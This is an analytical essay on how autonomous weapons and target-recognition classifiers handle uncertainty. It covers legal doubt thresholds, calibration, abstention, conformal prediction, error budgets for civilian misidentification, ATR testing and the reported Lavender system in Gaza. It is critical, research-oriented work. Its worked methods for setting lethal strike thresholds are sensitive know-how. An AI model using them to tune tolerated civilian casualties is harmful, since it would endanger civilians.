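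In this rule, p is the probability that the target is *lawful*, but a classifier gives the probability of a label. Suppose a candidate is a T-72 with probability 0.95, and 90% of the T-72s in the area are enemy tanks still in service. If everything that isn't a T-72 is civilian, the probability that the target is lawful is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. A system that compared the label probability with a threshold of 0.9 would therefore accept a candidate whose probability of being lawful is below the threshold.

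Minimising expected loss is one way to interpret "doubt", but the Protocol does not require it. This interpretation is useful mainly because it shows that setting a threshold involves a value judgment. It covers only whether the target is lawful. An attack that meets the threshold may still be disproportionate because of the harm to people nearby.

### The Schmitt and Schauss formula

Schmitt and Schauss reject the idea of a single threshold that an attacker must cross before every strike. They argue that it neither matches military practice nor balances military necessity against humanity, as the rest of the law does. On their view, an attacker may accept more uncertainty about a valuable target than about a minor one. They write the condition for attacking as

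VDE · PDE > VUH · PUH

where VDE is the value of the effect the attacker wants, PDE the probability of achieving it, VUH the value given to unintended harm to civilians or civilian objects, and PUH the probability of that harm. They then break down the two probabilities:

PDE = PTI · PKD · NKD

PUH = PTM · PKD

PTI is the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly, and PTM is the probability that the supposed military objective is really a protected person or object. PKD is the probability that the strike will cause the intended death or damage. NKD is how closely that death or damage is connected to the effect the attacker wants. For example, killing a commander may badly disrupt an insurgent group, or a deputy may take over the same evening.

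The formula is closely related to the loss-ratio rule. PTM is the reverse of PTI, so it equals 1 − PTI. If the strike is equally likely to kill whoever is there, PKD cancels, and the condition becomes

PTI > VUH / (VUH + NKD · VDE).

When NKD is 1, this is the same threshold as before, with VUH as L1 and VDE as L2. In an example with invented values, VUH is 9. The threshold is then 0.9 for a low-level fighter with a VDE of 1 and 0.5 for a commander with a VDE of 9. If a capable deputy reduces NKD to 0.5, the threshold for the commander rises to about 0.67.

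Buildings complicate the calculation because PKD may differ between a military building and a civilian one. Schmitt and Schauss mention an attacker who mistakes an ordinary civilian structure for a hardened military one. If the bomb has a 0.6 chance of destroying a bunker and a 0.9 chance of destroying a house, the values that gave a threshold of 0.5 for the commander give a threshold of 0.6 for the building.

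For a target with a VDE of 27 and an NKD of 1, the formula gives 0.25, which would permit an attack on someone three times as likely to be a civilian as a lawful target. Schmitt and Schauss accept that mere speculation can never justify an attack, but the formula contains no such minimum. Schmitt had earlier supported a stricter rule. Articles of War's *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023) quotes a 2016 proposal by Schmitt, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman that the American manual should recognise a presumption of civilian status whenever the preponderance of evidence points that way. That presumption would rule out the attack at 0.25, however important the target.

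Schmitt and Schauss warn against treating their formulae as "mechanical deterministic calculations". They write that nobody can express the value of an attack's effect mathematically or calculate precisely how certain that effect is. They offer the formulae as a way of thinking and leave commanders to judge when they are certain enough.

A weapon applies a stored threshold mechanically. A commander could choose the threshold for each mission and target type after weighing the factors in the formula, which would preserve some of the judgment that Schmitt and Schauss want. But those factors can change after launch. In one of their examples, an attack on forces retreating in disarray is usually worth less than an attack on forces engaged in fighting. A weapon launched while the enemy was advancing would still apply the threshold for an advance after the enemy began to retreat.

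### Minimum certainty

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, argues that a soldier may not intentionally kill someone without a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant, however great the military advantage. According to Schmitt and Schauss, Haque requires in a later book that the evidence that the target is lawful clearly outweigh the contrary evidence and be substantial enough to justify forming a belief at all.

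Above the minimum, the certainty required depends on what is at stake. Haque imagines a soldier watching three armed men. If they threaten nobody immediately, the soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, the soldier need only be "reasonably confident" that they are about to do so. If they seem about to attack a substantially larger number, a reasonable belief is enough. The requirement is stricter than it would be if it depended only on the number of lives at stake, because Haque holds that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone else from killing. In the loss-ratio rule, L1 would therefore exceed L2 even if the same number of lives depended on each mistake.

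*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) challenges both parts. It replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, partly because relying on beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. It also argues that counting the difference between killing and letting die above the threshold double-counts it, and that the difference carries little weight anyway when combatants owe special duties to one another. A preponderance is easier to apply to a classifier than a belief, because an engineer can express it as p > 0.5.

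Corn's proposal, which Schmitt and Schauss also summarise, borrows from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, under which more intrusive searches need stronger grounds. To attack enemy soldiers and equipment, Corn would require the equivalent of reasonable suspicion. The standard would rise to probable cause for objects normally in civilian use, a preponderance of the evidence for civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and clear and convincing information for unconventional targets outside areas of active fighting.

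A weapon could easily store one of these tiers for each target type, but the lower tiers are troubling when translated into numbers. American courts do not require probable cause to reach "more likely than not", so a literal translation could let the weapon attack a house that was probably civilian. That is hard to reconcile with a presumption that houses are civilian. Corn was writing about human judgment in context and may well not accept the translation.

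A specification can combine Haque's minimum with the loss-ratio rule by using whichever threshold is higher. With a minimum of 0.5, the very valuable target that needed only 0.25 would need more than 0.5, while the low-level fighter would still need 0.9. This seems the safest starting point, because overestimating a target's value could not push the threshold below the minimum.

### Evidence that leaves the doubt unchanged

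Any threshold depends on a well-calibrated probability, but observers can become more confident without gaining any evidence. In September 2015, coalition aircraft destroyed the homes of the Razzo family in Mosul and killed four people. According to the coalition's report, which Haque describes in Just Security, drones had watched the homes for 95 minutes over three days and recorded unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles, but no women or children. The coalition took this as a sign of controlled access to a building used by Islamic State. It did not consider the absence of weapons unusual, because the group often hid them.

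Haque objects that men opening a gate are equally consistent with a family home. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, also implies that such footage should not change the estimate. The rule multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the building is military divided by its probability if the building is civilian. If the probability of a military building was 0.3 before the flights, and 60% of either kind of building would produce such footage, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.3. If 60% of military buildings but only 20% of civilian buildings would produce it, the ratio is 3 and the probability rises to about 0.56.

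Haque concludes that, on the facts the coalition disclosed, the strike violated the doubt rule under every plausible reading. A classifier can make the coalition's mistake if its developers train it on many pictures of militant compounds and few of ordinary homes, because it would learn how often men open gates at militant compounds but not how often they do so elsewhere.

### Calibrated probabilities

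Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, treats misidentification by an autonomous weapon as a possible case of doubt under Articles 50 and 52. Articles of War's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes an imaginary loitering munition that identifies armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. The probability that an object it classifies as an armoured vehicle really is one depends on both figures and on how many armoured vehicles and school buses are on the roads.

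The loss-ratio rule needs that probability, and a classifier's raw score may not be one, even if it lies between 0 and 1. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency: of the cases scored 0.9, nine in ten are correct. Testers check it by grouping objects with similar scores and counting. These invented results come from a test on 1,000 objects:

| Score | Objects | Real targets | Actual frequency | Gap |
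|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 164 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 200 | 70 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 25 | 0.05 | 0 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of objects in each group. Here it is 0.2 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.046. This average looks small even though the largest gap is in the group the weapon would attack. With a threshold of 0.9, the weapon would attack all 200 objects in the top row. About 10 of those attacks would be mistakes if the scores were accurate, but the actual number would be 36. A requirement for a target classifier should therefore limit the error among high scores as well as the average.

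Engineers can often repair calibration after training. Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the larger networks of the time were more overconfident than older, smaller ones. They corrected much of this by dividing each network's internal scores by a single number, chosen using separate labelled data. The correction makes confidence more realistic without changing which label scores highest. In the example above, it would replace 0.95 with 0.82, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so the weapon would attack nothing. The classifier could not distinguish targets well enough for that threshold, but this was not apparent from the uncorrected scores.

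A classifier that gave every object in this test a score of 0.319, the overall share of targets, would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it could not tell any two objects apart. A classifier can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in particular settings. Suppose 100 objects in open desert and 100 in a town all score 0.9, and 98 of the first group and 82 of the second are targets. Overall, 180 of the 200 are targets, which matches the score, but the risk of a mistake in the town is 18%, nearly twice the 10% that the score implies. Testers need to check calibration separately for each setting and each type of object that the classifier might confuse with a target.

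### Abstention

A classifier that must label every object will guess on the hard ones. Selective classification allows it to abstain and either leave the object unattacked or refer it to a person. Coverage is the share of objects the classifier decides, and selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. If a classifier labels 100 objects and gets 12 wrong, its coverage is 1 and its selective risk is 0.12. If it labels only the 70 it is most confident about and gets 3 wrong, coverage falls to 0.7 and selective risk to about 0.04.

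Abstention requires the classifier to rank its decisions accurately by risk, which is different from being well calibrated. If the riskiest objects receive high scores, abstaining on low-scoring ones won't help much.

When a person is available, the loss-ratio rule produces two thresholds. Suppose L1 is 9, L2 is 1, and referring a case adds a loss of 0.3 in time and attention. Assume for simplicity that the person always decides correctly. The weapon should attack without referral only if (1 − p) × 9 is below 0.3, so p must exceed about 0.97. It should dismiss the object if p is below 0.3. Everything in between goes to the person, including candidates at 0.93 that would have exceeded the single threshold of 0.9. If the weapon has lost its radio link, referral is impossible and abstaining means sparing the object, so the single threshold applies again. A designer might still keep the 0.97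 threshold, since losing the link doesn't make the identification more reliable.

Few published results cover abstention by current military classifiers, but language models, which some decision-support systems now use, provide some evidence. In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Its share of correct answers was 2 percentage points lower and its share of errors 49 points lower, but it was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

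In the accompanying paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to tests that give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. They suggest stating a confidence target t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With a target of 0.9, the deduction is nine points, the same nine-to-one ratio as in the targeting example. Another 2025 paper, *AbstentionBench* by Kirichenko and colleagues, found that training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at abstaining from unanswerable questions. Newer models have replaced those in both papers, and answering factual questions is very different from classifying infrared images. The lesson about scoring probably still applies, because a contractor whose classifier earns credit only for correct declarations has little reason to build one that abstains.

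### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction is a more formal way to decide when to abstain. The system gives a set of possible labels instead of one, and the set grows when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a classifier gives every object scores for "tank", "truck" and "bus" that add up to 1. An engineer runs it on 99 labelled images left out of training and records the score of each image's correct label. For a 90% guarantee, the engineer sorts these scores from highest to lowest and uses the 90th as the threshold. If that score is 0.20, the system keeps every label that scores at least 0.20 for each new object.

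An object with scores of 0.93 for tank, 0.05 for truck and 0.02 for bus gets the set {tank}. One with scores of 0.72, 0.22 and 0.06 gets {tank, truck}. If the rule is to attack only when the set is {tank}, the weapon does not attack the second object.

If the new objects come from the same mixture of cases as the 99 images, the set is guaranteed to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the classifier is. A poor classifier produces larger sets.

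The 90% guarantee applies to all objects together, so it does not ensure that 90% of attacks are correct, since attacks happen only when the set is {tank}. Out of 100 objects, 30 might get that set, and all 10 of the permitted mistakes might be among them. One attack in three would then be wrong without breaching the guarantee.

Calibrating each class separately works better for this purpose. If the engineer calibrates on images of buses only and sets the permitted error at 1%, on average no more than 1% of buses will get a set that leaves out "bus", and only those could be attacked as tanks. This requires at least 99 images of buses, or 999 for a limit of 0.1%. The images must also be independent, so a thousand frames from one video of one bus would not be enough.

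### New conditions and unknown objects

Both calibration and conformal guarantees can fail when the data shift, so that cases in use differ from those in testing. Snow, a new sensor or a different mix of traffic can cause this. Ovadia and colleagues tested the effect of shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) by adding increasing amounts of blur, noise and other distortion to images. Accuracy fell, but the models' confidence did not fall enough to match, so calibration worsened. Corrections that worked well on clean images were much less reliable on distorted ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped more but did not remove the problem.

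In war, an enemy causes some of the shift in the data deliberately by painting a truck, building a decoy or hiding among civilian traffic, possibly in response to the last attack. A guarantee that depends on the next object resembling the previous ones offers little protection against such changes.

An object that belongs to no known class causes a different failure. Many classifiers compute a raw score for each label and use a function called softmax to convert the scores into shares that add up to 1. The shares depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for tank, truck and bus give "tank" a share of about 0.94, and so do raw scores of −6, −9 and −10. If a high raw score means a strong resemblance, the first object looks like a tank, while the second looks like none of the three but is closest to a tank. The second object might be a combine harvester,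 yet its "tank" share would clear a threshold of 0.9.

Haque's requirement that evidence be substantial enough to support any belief would exclude the harvester, because the classifier has almost no evidence about it. The share of 0.94 does not reflect this lack of evidence. Conformal prediction does not help either, because "combine harvester" is not on the list of labels. The prediction set will be {tank}, and no set could contain the correct label.

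Developers can add a separate check for whether an object resembles anything in the training data, and make the system abstain when it does not. They can also train the classifier to score each label independently, so that every label can receive a low score. Under the doubt rule an unrecognised object should count as civilian, so "none of these" is a safe default. But the check has its own threshold and error rate, which testers can measure only on the unfamiliar objects they thought to include. A check that rejects every harvester and fire engine in the test may still accept a tractor towing a long irrigation pipe.

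## How many mistakes a mission may produce

Testers measure a classifier's error rate per object, such as the share of buses it mistakes for tanks. The number of wrongful attacks during a mission also depends on how many buses and tanks the weapon meets. Trumbull shows how much this matters in Articles of War with an imaginary munition that recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes 10% of school buses for them.

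Trumbull does not specify how many vehicles of each kind the weapon would examine. If it examines 20 armoured vehicles and 200 school buses once each, it declares on average 19.8 armoured vehicles (0.99 × 20) and 20 buses (0.10 × 200) as targets. Its predictive value is 19.8/39.8, or just under 0.50, so about half its declarations are wrong. For 99% of its declarations to be right, it could declare only 0.2 buses for every 19.8 armoured vehicles. Its error rate on buses would have to fall from 10% to 0.1%, which would take thousands of trials to demonstrate.

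### The effect of the mix

The general formula is

predictive value = (d × T) / (d × T + f × N)

where d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate, T the number of targets and N the number of non-targets. The table keeps Trumbull's two rates and changes only the traffic.

| Armoured vehicles | School buses | Correct declarations | Buses declared | Predictive value | Bus error rate needed for 0.99 |
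|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 198 | 2 | 0.99 | 10% |
| 20 | 20 | 19.8 | 2 | 0.91 | 1% |
| 20 | 200 | 19.8 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 19.8 | 200 | 0.09 | 0.01% |

The same weapon that is almost always right against an armoured column is almost always wrong in a city. A test with equal numbers of each vehicle would give a predictive value of 0.91, which would badly mislead a buyer who planned to use the weapon over a town. Better detection hardly helps, because a weapon that recognised every armoured vehicle would still declare 20 buses to be targets, along with the 20 real ones.

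The mix can also change during a mission. Once the enemy has withdrawn its armoured vehicles, every further declaration is wrong, and the classifier's scores may not show this.

The calculation assumes one look at each bus, but a munition that circles for hours may examine the same bus five times. If the looks were independent, the chance of at least one mistaken declaration would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A bus that the classifier gets wrong once will probably look similar on the next pass, so the real figure is likely between 10% and 41%. The number of munitions limits the total harm. Ten single-use munitions sent into the traffic with 200 buses would hit about five buses.

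### Dividing a tolerated number among the stages

An error budget works backwards from a tolerated number of wrongful attacks. Suppose a force will accept 0.1 per mission, an average of one in every ten missions, with 20 armoured vehicles and 200 buses on the roads. A strike can reach a bus by more than one route. The detector may pass the bus on, the classifier may mislabel it, and the person checking the image may fail to notice. Alternatively, the system may identify an armoured vehicle correctly, lose it behind a building and pick up a bus on the other side. Engineers multiply the rates along each route and then add the routes together. With invented rates, the budget might look like this:

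| Route | Calculation | Wrongful attacks per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 200 buses × 0.6 (detector passes them on) × 0.005 (classifier mislabels them) × 0.1 (human check misses the error) | 0.06 |
| Tracking | 19.8 correct declarations × 0.0015 (tracker switches to a bus) | 0.03 |
| Reserve for unforeseen causes | | 0.01 |

The classifier's developer now has to meet an error rate of 0.5% on the buses that the detector passes on. Staying within the budget also depends heavily on the human check. If the radio link fails and nobody can look at the image, the first line rises from 0.06 to 0.6, and the mission uses six times its whole budget.

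A limit that sounds strict for one mission can allow many mistakes over a campaign. At 0.1 wrongful attacks per mission, 500 missions would produce about 50. Shoker and Dorsey report in *Testing the Limits* that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran. A force that identified 99% of 13,000 targets correctly would still make 130 mistakes. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that judging attacks one at a time, as under the laws of war, reveals almost nothing about the overall result once an army produces targets by the thousand. The arithmetic supports setting a limit for the campaign as well as for each mission.

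### Errors that occur together

Multiplying the rates along a route is correct only if the stages fail independently. Suppose a classifier misidentifies 10% of buses on average, and a person looking at the same images also misidentifies 10%. Multiplying the two rates gives a 1% chance that both will misidentify a given bus.

Now suppose that one bus in ten is in heavy dust. The classifier and the person each mistake 55% of the dusty buses and 5% of the rest, which still averages 10%. Both fail on about 30% of the dusty buses (0.55 × 0.55) and 0.25% of the others (0.05 × 0.05). Overall, both fail on 3.25% of buses, or 6.5 in 200, more than three times the prediction.

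The budget therefore needs to use the rate at which the person misses buses *that the classifier has misclassified*. That rate is 32.5% in this example, although the person misses only 10% of buses in general. Testers can measure this rate only by showing people the classifier's own mistakes. A second classifier won't help much if it learned from the same pictures, but a different kind of sensor that works through dust might.

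People can also make the same mistake as the machine because they trust it. Human Rights Watch (2024) notes that people with this tendency, known as automation bias, may keep relying on an automated output even when other information contradicts it. Shoker and Dorsey argue that evaluators should test the whole arrangement, including the operators, the command structure and the pace of work. They report that the United States credits AI systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day in Iran. Spending an hour checking each target would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts, while one person spending 20 seconds on each could finish in under six hours. The budget line for human checking should state the time and staff available, because the miss rate depends on both.

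Correlation also affects how mistakes are spread across missions, because weapons that share a classifier share its flaws. An average of 0.1 wrongful attacks per mission could mean one bus attacked in every tenth mission, or ten buses attacked in a single mission out of a hundred. A commander might accept the first pattern but not the second.

### Separate lines for different groups

The overall error rate can be low even when the risk to a small group is high. Suppose a weapon meets 900 cars, 80 lorries and 20 ambulances, and its rate of mistaking them for targets is 0.1% for cars, 2.5% for lorries and 20% for ambulances. On average it would wrongly declare 0.9 cars, 2 lorries and 4 ambulances to be targets, an overall error rate of 0.69%. Each ambulance is 200 times as likely as a car to be declared a target. If the specification limited only the overall rate, to 0.69%, the developer could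 cut the error rate on cars to 0.01%, let the rate on ambulances rise to 24%, and still meet the limit.

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues adapt a framework from climate policy that treats the source of harm, the people exposed to it, and whatever makes those people more vulnerable as separate factors. They list people with disabilities, marginalised communities, and women and girls among those who may face greater risks. A classifier that looks for long weapons might mistake a person's crutches for one, and a test set might include so few people on crutches that misclassifying all of them would barely change the average error rate.

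Mistakes also vary in severity. A mistaken strike on a parked car may kill nobody, while one on a full school bus may kill dozens, so a budget could limit expected deaths in addition to the number of mistaken attacks. It also needs separate entries for people who are surrendering and for bystanders near a correctly identified target, because a budget for mistaken attacks would otherwise leave those bystanders out.

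### Who could set the tolerated number

Whoever chooses the tolerated number of mistakes has to justify it by comparison, usually with human performance. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, point out that supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons both compare the weapons with soldiers but seldom examine how well soldiers perform.

Soldiers have a poor record of identifying targets. Human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. In Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq, friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American Bradley fighting vehicles and Abrams tanks that were lost. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear all impair soldiers' judgment, and gunners who expect to see the enemy are more likely to identify an unknown vehicle as hostile. In one set of experiments, people holding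 a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns.

These figures are shares of the harm done, but a benchmark needs the number of mistakes per decision. The 27 vehicles make up 77% of the losses partly because the Iraqis destroyed so few. If the Iraqis had destroyed another 100, the share would have fallen to 20% even though American crews had made the same number of mistakes. To calculate an error rate, researchers would also need to know how often crews saw a friendly vehicle and held their fire. To get better evidence, Trabucco and Heller propose breaking a situation into tasks, such as telling a sickle from a rifle when women are cutting grass near the site of an earlier attack, and comparing people with machines on each one. Their conclusion that machines may eventually do better in some situations is plausible, but researchers cannot derive a tolerated number of mistakes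 from the available data.

Even a good benchmark of human performance would not account for the number of attacks. A machine that makes half as many mistakes per decision as a human but carries out ten times as many attacks produces five times as many mistakes.

A force could instead compare the new weapon with existing ones. Trumbull notes that long-range conventional weapons also involve uncertainty, because circumstances can change between launch and detonation. The useful comparison is with other ways to carry out the same mission, measured in wrongful attacks per target destroyed. In the traffic with 200 buses, Trumbull's weapon hits about one bus for every armoured vehicle. If a piloted aircraft could do the job with one mistake in fifty, the duty to choose weapons with a view to sparing civilians would count heavily against Trumbull's weapon. The basis for comparison would also change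 as technology improved. Shoker and Dorsey argue that when technology makes further precautions feasible, it can raise the standard a military has to meet.

Blanchard and colleagues propose that assessors place each risk in a matrix by likelihood and severity, and consider how good the evidence for both is. A forum with many kinds of stakeholders would then decide how much risk the community is willing to take. The paper cites a similar British approach to industrial safety, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. Such a process would at least bring the choice into the open. But the paper acknowledges that the community is hard to define when the risk is international. Unlike a factory's neighbours, who can attend a public meeting about the factory, civilians in an enemy's town have little prospect of a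 say in how many errors the attacker accepts.

### Which rule covers an expected mistake

Suppose a commander knows from the test report that about half the declared targets will be school buses, and launches Trumbull's weapon anyway. The commander doesn't want to hit any bus and cannot know which ones the weapon will hit. Lawyers could classify the expected mistakes under several rules, and the choice of rule affects how many are tolerable.

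The doubt rule and the duty to verify both concern the particular object, so the relevant figure is the predictive value. At just under 0.50, this weapon fails even a "more likely than not" standard. Trumbull notes, however, that the law does not impose strict liability (liability without fault) for civilian harm. It judges combatants on the information they had or reasonably should have had. In a 2024 statement on Gaza, the Israeli military (IDF) similarly said that commanders assess proportionality on what they know before a strike, not on the results. This protects a commander whose carefully tested weapon unexpectedly hits a bus, but it gives much less protection to one who had the test report, because that commander knew the expected error rate.

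The ban on indiscriminate attacks might also apply, but it is more likely to prohibit launching Trumbull's weapon over a town than to prohibit the weapon itself. A weapon that hits buses as often as tanks seems impossible to aim at a specific military objective, and Blanchard and colleagues quote the ICRC's recommendation that states rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, notably because of their indiscriminate effects. But Trumbull's weapon is fairly predictable on average, and it would not hit school buses if it were used in a desert where there are none.

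Proportionality fits less well, because when the munition dives into a bus, the bus is the object of the attack and there is no military advantage to weigh against the harm. Trumbull does use the language of balancing, calling the risk to a bus full of children seemingly unacceptable given the modest advantage of destroying one armoured vehicle. But balancing works only if "the attack" means the whole launch, weighing 20 buses against 19.8 armoured vehicles.

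That reading is dangerous because a force could justify any number of mistaken strikes by destroying enough valuable targets. It seems safer to apply the doubt rule to each declaration first, then use proportionality to assess the danger to people near the target. Trumbull argues that commanders can often reduce the uncertainty by restricting where and when they use the weapon.

### Lavender

The best-known reported case of an army accepting a measured error rate is Lavender, a decision-support system. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the system marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to the article's text in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100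 on how likely they were to be a militant, and anyone above a threshold became a potential target.

About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff reportedly checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that Lavender was about 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved its sweeping use. The 90% is a predictive value because the sample included only people Lavender had marked. If it held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were not militants. That is a false alarm rate of less than 0.2% in a population of 2.3 million, which would look excellent in a test report.

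There are several reasons to doubt that the 90% held. An officer identified as B. said the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. Lowering the threshold normally reduces the predictive value, so the 90% measured in the sample would not have applied on those days. The labels were also questionable. A source who had worked with the data science team said some civil defence workers were labelled as Hamas operatives in the training data. Affiliation with Hamas is a looser test than membership of its armed wing, and even looser than the ICRC's test of continuous combat function.

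The learning method also makes errors hard to measure. Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool using the same technology, relies on positive unlabelled learning. Developers train such a system on known militants and a large group of people whose status is unknown, and it flags others who resemble the militants. Without a set of confirmed civilians, nobody can directly calculate how often the system wrongly marks a civilian as a militant.

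The reported human check illustrates correlated errors. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that the person was male, for instance by listening to a voice. This could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man. B. said that the most common mistake arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, brother or other man, who would pass the check. Other people marked in error included police officers, militants' relatives and people who shared an operative's name and nickname. An army that set a separate error limit for each of these groups might have noticed the pattern.

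"Mistakes were treated statistically," one source said. Some officers defended this approach. One argued that there was no time to investigate every junior militant. B. trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". That is a serious argument for comparing machines with people as they actually are in war. It does not show that 20 seconds was all that was feasible, since the officers also described constant pressure to produce more targets.

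Even if the 90% figure were correct, we could infer little from it about the share of civilians among the dead. Two sources said that the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and another gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. If 100 strikes on houses like that one killed everyone inside, and 10 were aimed at the wrong man, they would kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. Officers also said that the intended target was sometimes not at home, an error that checking his identity cannot detect.

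The IDF rejects much of this account. It said in 2024 that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that the "system" was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to verify each target independently and that commanders assessed each strike individually. The denial that it used AI for these purposes is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, with staff then setting a threshold, but stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture supports the account of how the scoring worked, but it doesn't establish how carefully analysts checked the results in this war.

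No one can calculate the number of mistaken strikes from the 37,000 people on the list, because not all of them were attacked. One source said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while another described the list growing to tens of thousands a few weeks into the war. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used such tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

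Later reporting has added evidence about civilian deaths but no better measurement of Lavender's errors. In 2025 Middle East Eye reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, when the total death toll was about 53,000. Those fighters were 17% of the total, but the other 83% could include bystanders and unnamed fighters as well as people attacked by mistake. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak about their research paper on Lavender, also describes a score and an adjustable threshold. The paper argues that using the system leads to systematic violations of the law.

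The dispute revived in September 2026 with the release of *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) says the film draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel. The IDF rejected the allegations and said nobody could verify who the witnesses were. According to i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026), a military official said targeting has seven stages and the interviewees had worked only in the first. If so, later stages may have caught some of the mistakes the interviewees described. To judge how many, outsiders would need to know how often those stages rejected a target and whether the people in them had evidence that the first stage lacked.

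## How target recognition systems are tested

The rates in an error budget come from tests, but engineers designed many ATR tests to compare competing systems. They run each system on the same images and see which one finds more targets with fewer false alarms. These tests are less useful for estimating how often a system would mistake a civilian vehicle for a target somewhere it hasn't been tested.

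### Conditions and bins

Testers begin with a list of targets and a choice of operating conditions, meaning everything about the target, sensor, surroundings and settings that affects how well the system works. *Definitions and Performance Measures* includes damage to the target, the sensor's downward viewing angle, nearby tree lines, and the system's assumptions about how common each target is. Collecting images under those conditions can involve renting a test range and foreign tanks, hiring drivers for the tanks, and paying for aircraft by the flight hour. According to the chapter, image collection is often the main cost of developing an automatic target recognition system.

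Testers then sort the images into bins according to the conditions under which they were taken. For example, the US Army's DSIAC dataset, recorded in 2006, contains videos of vehicles at nine distances, from 1 to 5 kilometres, by day and by night, according to *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024). Distance and time of day alone give 18 bins. Each video has 1,800 frames, but successive frames are almost identical, and the vehicles drive in rough circles against similar backgrounds. The dataset therefore covers distance well but includes very little variety in terrain. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) lists ten types of vehicle in the dataset. Only two are civilian, a pickup and a sport vehicle, and the dataset treats both as targets.

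Analysts first label the images, which makes the ground truth partly a matter of opinion. Testers then run the system on images its developers have not seen and plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate separately for each bin. A single overall figure can be badly misleading. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose image model to classify 289 vehicle images cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. It got 81% right on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third, depending on the quality of the video. The average is 71%, which is too low for two of the videos and far too high for the other.

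Testers have often varied only one condition at a time. Higdon criticises this practice in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation* (2001), a US Air Force thesis. Suppose a system detects 90% of tanks in the open, 75% under camouflage and 80% behind an earth bank. Subtracting both losses predicts 65% for a camouflaged tank behind a bank. The real figure might be 40%, because the net hides the turret and the bank hides most of the rest, but testers would only find this out by testing the two conditions together. Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations, so testing every combination of ten conditions takes 1,024 tests, compared with 11 if testers vary one at a time. Higdon recommends testing a well-chosen fraction of the combinations. More than a decade later, *A Compact Methodology to Understand, Evaluate, and Predict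 the Performance* (2014) found that most evaluation methods left operating conditions out of their calculations.

Even a full set of curves predicts performance only on data that resemble the test images, as *Definitions and Performance Measures* warns. In *Automatic target recognition (ATR) evaluation theory*, Pierson and Ross (2000) call the field performance of an ATR system "extraordinarily difficult to estimate". They contrast ATR with breast cancer detection and reading printed text, where engineers understand the range of possible cases very well.

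The textbook chapter describes training a system on night images and testing it on day images as a typical unfair test. A company competing for a contract could reasonably object to such a test. But for a lawyer, this kind of mismatch may be the most informative part of the test, because wartime conditions are unlikely to stay within those covered in training.

### What counts as a detection
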